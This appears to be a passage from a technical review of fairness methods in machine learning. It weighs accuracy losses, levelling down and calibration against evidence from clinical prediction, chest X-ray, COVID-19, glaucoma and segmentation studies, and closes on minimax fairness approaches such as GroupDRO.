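More accurate property assessments can be less fair. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, and appeals usually lower an assessment. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth of sale prices appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Correcting only the assessments of expensive homes can make the whole set more accurate and more regressive.

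This study provides little evidence about dependence penalties, because its gains came from adding information. Its definition of fairness is also closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity. It is based on errors relative to the true value, so a model with no errors is completely fair. Smith and colleagues add that fairness and accuracy may conflict more often where assessments are already close to the best that the data allow.

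### Telling an unavoidable cost from an avoidable one

Accuracy must fall when the labels are the right standard, the ordinary model already makes the best use of the inputs, and its decisions violate the chosen definition of fairness. The penalty can then only work by reversing decisions that were more likely right than wrong. If the labels are biased or the model is weak, reducing dependence may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Under demographic parity, accuracy tends to fall more when the groups' base rates differ more, when the labels are easier to predict, and when the permitted gap is smaller.

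Cruz and Hardt's comparison with group thresholds can help separate the sources of an accuracy loss. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and a parity gap of 0.20. Applying group thresholds to its scores reduces the gap to 0.05 and accuracy to 80%, while an adversary reaches the same gap with 77% accuracy. Reducing the gap with the ordinary model's scores therefore accounts for two of the adversary's five lost percentage points, though better inputs or a better model might change that amount. The other three come from using the adversary instead of thresholds.

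The three-point loss may come from the missing group label rather than a fault in the training, because a model that runs without the label may be unable to match thresholds that use it. Comparing the adversary with other methods that also run without the label, such as an HSIC penalty, can help identify the cause. If they all lose about three points, the missing label is the likely cause, but if only the adversary does, its training is probably at fault.

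Checking the labels requires evidence from outside the data set. For example, a lender could grant loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and record how many repay. Even a small sample would show whether rejected applicants from one group repay more often than their scores predict.

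## Who bears the loss: evidence from medicine and elsewhere

Overall accuracy does not show whose predictions get worse when a penalty makes a model less accurate. On the Adult data, for example, adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy mainly for women. A smaller gap between groups can hide losses too. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. Retraining could close the gap by bringing detection in both groups to 90%, 80% or 70%. At 70%, the model misses more cancers in group A and finds no more in group B.

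Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that ordinary fairness reports hide this because they give only the difference between the groups' rates.

### How a penalty can level down

Equalized odds at every threshold requires the groups to have identical ROC curves, as Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) note in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. An equalized-odds penalty on the scores is meant to produce this. If the available inputs predict an illness less well in group B, no training method can raise B's curve to the level A's could reach. The penalty can then reach zero only if the scores in A become less informative.

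Equal opportunity at a single threshold leaves more freedom, since a lower threshold in B detects more cancers there, though it also produces more false alarms. But the definition requires only equal detection rates, at any level. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that training arrives at the level that reduces accuracy least. As with the eight loan applicants, this usually means reversing uncertain decisions in both groups, which raises the detection rate in B and lowers it in A. A's loss counts as levelling down if B could have gained as much without it.

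Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, using methods other than dependence penalties, and found that the worse-off group's rates rose while the better-off group's fell. They concede that these results alone do not show whether the better-off group's rates had to fall.

### How a penalty damages calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches actual frequencies, so that 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 have the condition. When scores are calibrated within a group, the group's mean score equals its base rate. Demographic parity in scores therefore conflicts with calibration within groups whenever base rates differ. If the base rates are 0.3 and 0.1 and both groups have a mean score of 0.2, the risk estimates are on average 10 percentage points too low in the first group and 10 points too high in the second.

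Equalized odds has a similar effect. Suppose that in both groups the mean score is 0.6 among people with the condition and 0.1 among people without it. A group with base rate p then has a mean score of

0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p

The mean score is 0.25 for the group with a base rate of 0.3, which is too low, and 0.15 for the group with a base rate of 0.1, which is too high. For both groups to be calibrated, the mean scores of positives and negatives would have to be 1 and 0, which only a perfect classifier achieves. Rescaling each group's scores after training would restore calibration, but also the dependence that the penalty had removed.

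Calibration matters in medicine because guidelines often recommend treatment above a stated level of risk. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, warn that decisions based on models debiased for equalized odds are unlikely to match such guidelines. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients whose risk is above 20%, a model that understates risk in one group will leave some patients in that group untreated.

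### Penalties on hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues measured these effects in three databases, covering about 199,000 hospital patients at Stanford, 8.1 million hospital patients in insurance records and 26,000 patients in intensive care. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and the study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

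For each combination, the researchers tried an MMD penalty with a Gaussian kernel and a penalty on squared differences in mean predictions. They used each penalty to target demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity in turn, with ten weights between 0.001 and 10.

With few exceptions, raising the weight on an equalized-odds or equal-opportunity penalty steadily reduced performance in every group. It also generally worsened calibration within groups. Demographic-parity penalties had less consistent effects and sometimes barely changed performance.

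The readmission model for Stanford patients, trained without a penalty, provides a baseline for measuring losses. Its AUC, the chance that a readmitted patient scores higher than one who was not readmitted, was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients, and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the other groups. Its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the observed rate in every group.

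A demographic-parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69 in this test, an exception to the general pattern. But the test set had only about 780 Black patients, of whom roughly 45 were readmitted, so the gain could be due to chance.

When age was the sensitive attribute, the equal-opportunity penalty cut the measured violation of demographic parity, which it did not target, from 0.041 to 0.001. Performance fell sharply in every age group. A classifier that gave everyone nearly the same score would produce both results.

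Pfohl and colleagues caution that explicit fairness constraints might involve milder trade-offs than penalties. They also kept the network settings that suited the unpenalized model, which may have disadvantaged the penalized models.

### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They used about 376,000 chest X-rays from Boston and 223,000 from Stanford, and trained models to recognize a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease. They compared ordinary training with nine alternatives, including an adversary and an MMD penalty, both aimed at equalized odds.

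At high penalty weights, both methods closed the gaps in true and false positive rates between ethnic groups. But AUC and calibration became much worse than with ordinary training, and performance fell for every group. No weight improved overall performance for any group, because each gain in detecting positive cases came with more false positives. When the researchers chose the settings that gave the worst-served group its highest AUC, the penalties were so weak that the gaps remained.

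Part of the gap may have come from the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labeled as showing no disease, the label was correct for only 64.1%. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Equalizing error rates against such labels could mean making predictions worse for younger patients to match errors in older patients' labels.

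The problem extends beyond medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods, across a range of computer vision tasks, narrowed the equal opportunity gap by lowering the average true positive rate in every group.

### COVID-19 screening

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, reported a more favourable result. They trained a model to predict from blood tests and vital signs which emergency patients had COVID-19, alongside an adversary that predicted each patient's ethnicity from the model's score and the true label. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* describes an earlier clinical use of an adversary, in predicting cardiovascular risk.

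The researchers trained the model on patients in Oxford and tested it on 72,223 later or external admissions. They measured unfairness by the standard deviation of true and false positive rates across ethnic groups, shown here in percentage points:

| Hospitals | COVID-19 cases | True positive rates, ordinary | True positive rates, adversarial | False positive rates, ordinary | False positive rates, adversarial |
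|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

The AUC changed by between −0.010 and +0.001. In a separate test with the hospital as the sensitive attribute, the AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902, and the spread in true positive rates fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points.

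These results are consistent with the other two studies. Most of the improvements were tiny, and a penalty that removes little dependence should reduce accuracy only slightly. Even the largest improvement may be due to chance. At the average rate, only four or five of the 51 Chinese patients in the Oxford test data would have had COVID-19, so detecting one more or one fewer case would change that group's true positive rate by at least 20 percentage points.

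Like the gap between two groups, the standard deviation also doesn't show who gained or lost.

### Glaucoma detection since then

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) reports both outcomes with the same model, a version of CLIP adapted to detect glaucoma using the same data as FairCLIP. First, a language model rewrites each patient's clinical notes with demographic details removed or randomized, and training brings the representations of the versions together. Second, a loss term penalizes the mutual information between image features and sensitive attributes. Third, adversaries try to predict the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language from the image features.

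The researchers then tested the model on 1,158 eye photographs from Egypt, which came from a different type of camera. For this test they trained a new linear classifier on the model's image features. The table gives the AUC for each group, in percent:

| Data | Group | CLIP | FairEnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Asian | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Original | Black | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| Original | White | 67.0 | 73.4 |
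| Egyptian | Women | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| Egyptian | Men | 72.9 | 70.0 |
| Egyptian | Aged 0–30 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Egyptian | Aged 30–60 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| Egyptian | Aged 60–90 | 71.8 | 68.9 |

On the original data, AUC rose for every racial group and the parity gap fell from 9.7 to 3.2 points. On the Egyptian data, the parity gap fell from 2.2 to 1.1 points for gender and from about 4 to 2 for age, but every group's AUC fell. This looks like levelling down, although FairEnc's results on the Egyptian data varied by several points between trials. The loss may also come from the change of camera and population, which could have affected FairEnc's features more than CLIP's.

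A model can improve for every group while the gap between groups widens. On the original data, AUC rose by 5.7 points for non-Hispanic patients but only 2.9 for Hispanic patients, and the parity gap between them grew from 5.3 to 7.3 points. The original CLIP model would look better if judged only by this gap, even though its AUC was lower for both groups.

The adversary does not seem to account for the improvement on its own. Averaged over the four attributes, the parity gap was 7.1 points for CLIP, 8.6 with only the adversary and 5.1 with all three parts, though these differences are within the variation between trials.

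### Segmentation with biased labels

In image segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour. Annotators may outline objects less carefully in some groups' images. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) simulated this with photographs of faces by shrinking the outlines for a chosen share of the women and leaving the men's unchanged. They also used images of skin lesions, and for half of the darker-skinned group they used annotations from people who drew looser outlines.

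The measure of accuracy is the area that the prediction and the correct outline share, divided by the area that either covers. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, followed by the gap between the groups in points:

| Method | Faces, half of women's labels biased | Skin lesions, half of darker-skinned group's labels reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 / 5.5 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Adversary on the representation | 92.4 / 6.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
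| MMD on the representation | 92.8 / 6.3 | 80.0 / 13.0 |
| Subgroup conditioning | 96.8 / 0.5 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

On the faces, the adversary and the MMD penalty reduced accuracy and widened the gap, so women were worse off. On the skin lesions, both narrowed the gap, partly by lowering accuracy for lighter-skinned patients. If the mean accuracy weights both groups equally, the MMD penalty lowered accuracy for lighter skin by about 5 points and raised it for darker skin by less than 2.

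Parikh and colleagues' own method, subgroup conditioning, uses group information instead of removing it. During training, the network learns a separate annotation style for each group. In one version, it also ignores the outer edges of the outlines in the group with doubtful labels. When making predictions, it applies the more reliable group's style to everyone. This both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap, but it depends on knowing which group has the better labels. When the method chose that group automatically, the gap on the faces was 4.2 points instead of 0.5.

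Biased labels also distort the measurement of fairness. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the biased labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

### The argument against levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues base their ethical argument on an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital could reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk. This would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans, which are much less harmful than a missed cancer. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remained, the hospital could still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This would leave more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black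 patients.

Only strict egalitarianism, which treats equality as the sole value, clearly favours that last step. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. Other theories give priority to the worst off or hold that everyone should have enough, and neither aim requires harming one patient without helping another.

Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can hurt the group it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents had equal access, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents and left them without the pools they had sought to use.

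Some researchers defend equal error rates for their own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of error than others. This is a good reason to object to an unequal system, but it does not explain why adding errors in one group would benefit anyone.

### When one group's gain requires another's loss

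The argument is much weaker when a good is scarce. A university with 100 places cannot admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another. One group's loss then makes the other's gain possible, so it isn't levelling down in the sense defined above. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and give the example of college athletics. Few colleges could afford to fund every women's team as generously as the most prestigious men's teams, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets.

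They also accept some temporary levelling down as a form of protest. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until a court settled the law. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their claim.

Mittelstadt and colleagues treat accurate cancer screening as a good that isn't scarce, because detecting more cancers in women does not require missing more in men. That holds for the predictions, but follow-up scans may be limited. If a hospital can scan only 100 patients a month, moving ten scans from group A to group B might mean missing three more cancers in A and finding four more in B. Whether that is fair is a question about how to distribute a scarce good. If the hospital has spare scanners, it can add ten scans for B without taking any from A.

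### Raising the worst-served group's performance

Minimax fairness, an alternative to equalizing errors across groups, means making the highest error rate in any group as low as possible. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% in two groups, a second has 20% in both, and a third has 12% and 18%. The second has no gap, but the third is best under minimax fairness because its highest error rate is 18%, compared with 20% for the other two.

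The training method GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses. A typical version multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. For two groups with equal starting weights, losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and η = 1, the new weights are 0.43 and 0.57. Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels, first trains an ordinary model and then trains a second one with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong.

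In the chest X-ray study, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that no method, including these two, did better for the worst-served group than repeating examples from smaller groups until all groups were equally large. This balancing sometimes beat ordinary training, especially on AUC.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead. In the opening example, a hospital could require the model to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. The hospital would lower the threshold for B until its detection rate rose from 70% to 85%, and leave A at 90%. This requires group labels when the model is used, enough capacity for the extra scans, and a judgement that the additional cancers found are worth the false alarms.

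The cause of the gap determines whether performance can improve without more false alarms. More examples can help if a group is small in the training data, and corrected labels can help if its records contain more errors. If the inputs are less informative for a group, a better test or more information about each patient is needed. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues note that older patients may be harder to diagnose because they often have several illnesses. Reweighting the same X-rays cannot add information that the images lack, and in that case a remaining gap may be preferable to worse care for younger patients.

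Trying to improve the worst-served group first also makes it easier to change the model later. Developers can equalize a minimax model's error rates by making its predictions worse for the other groups, but it is much harder to turn an arbitrary model with equal error rates into a minimax model.
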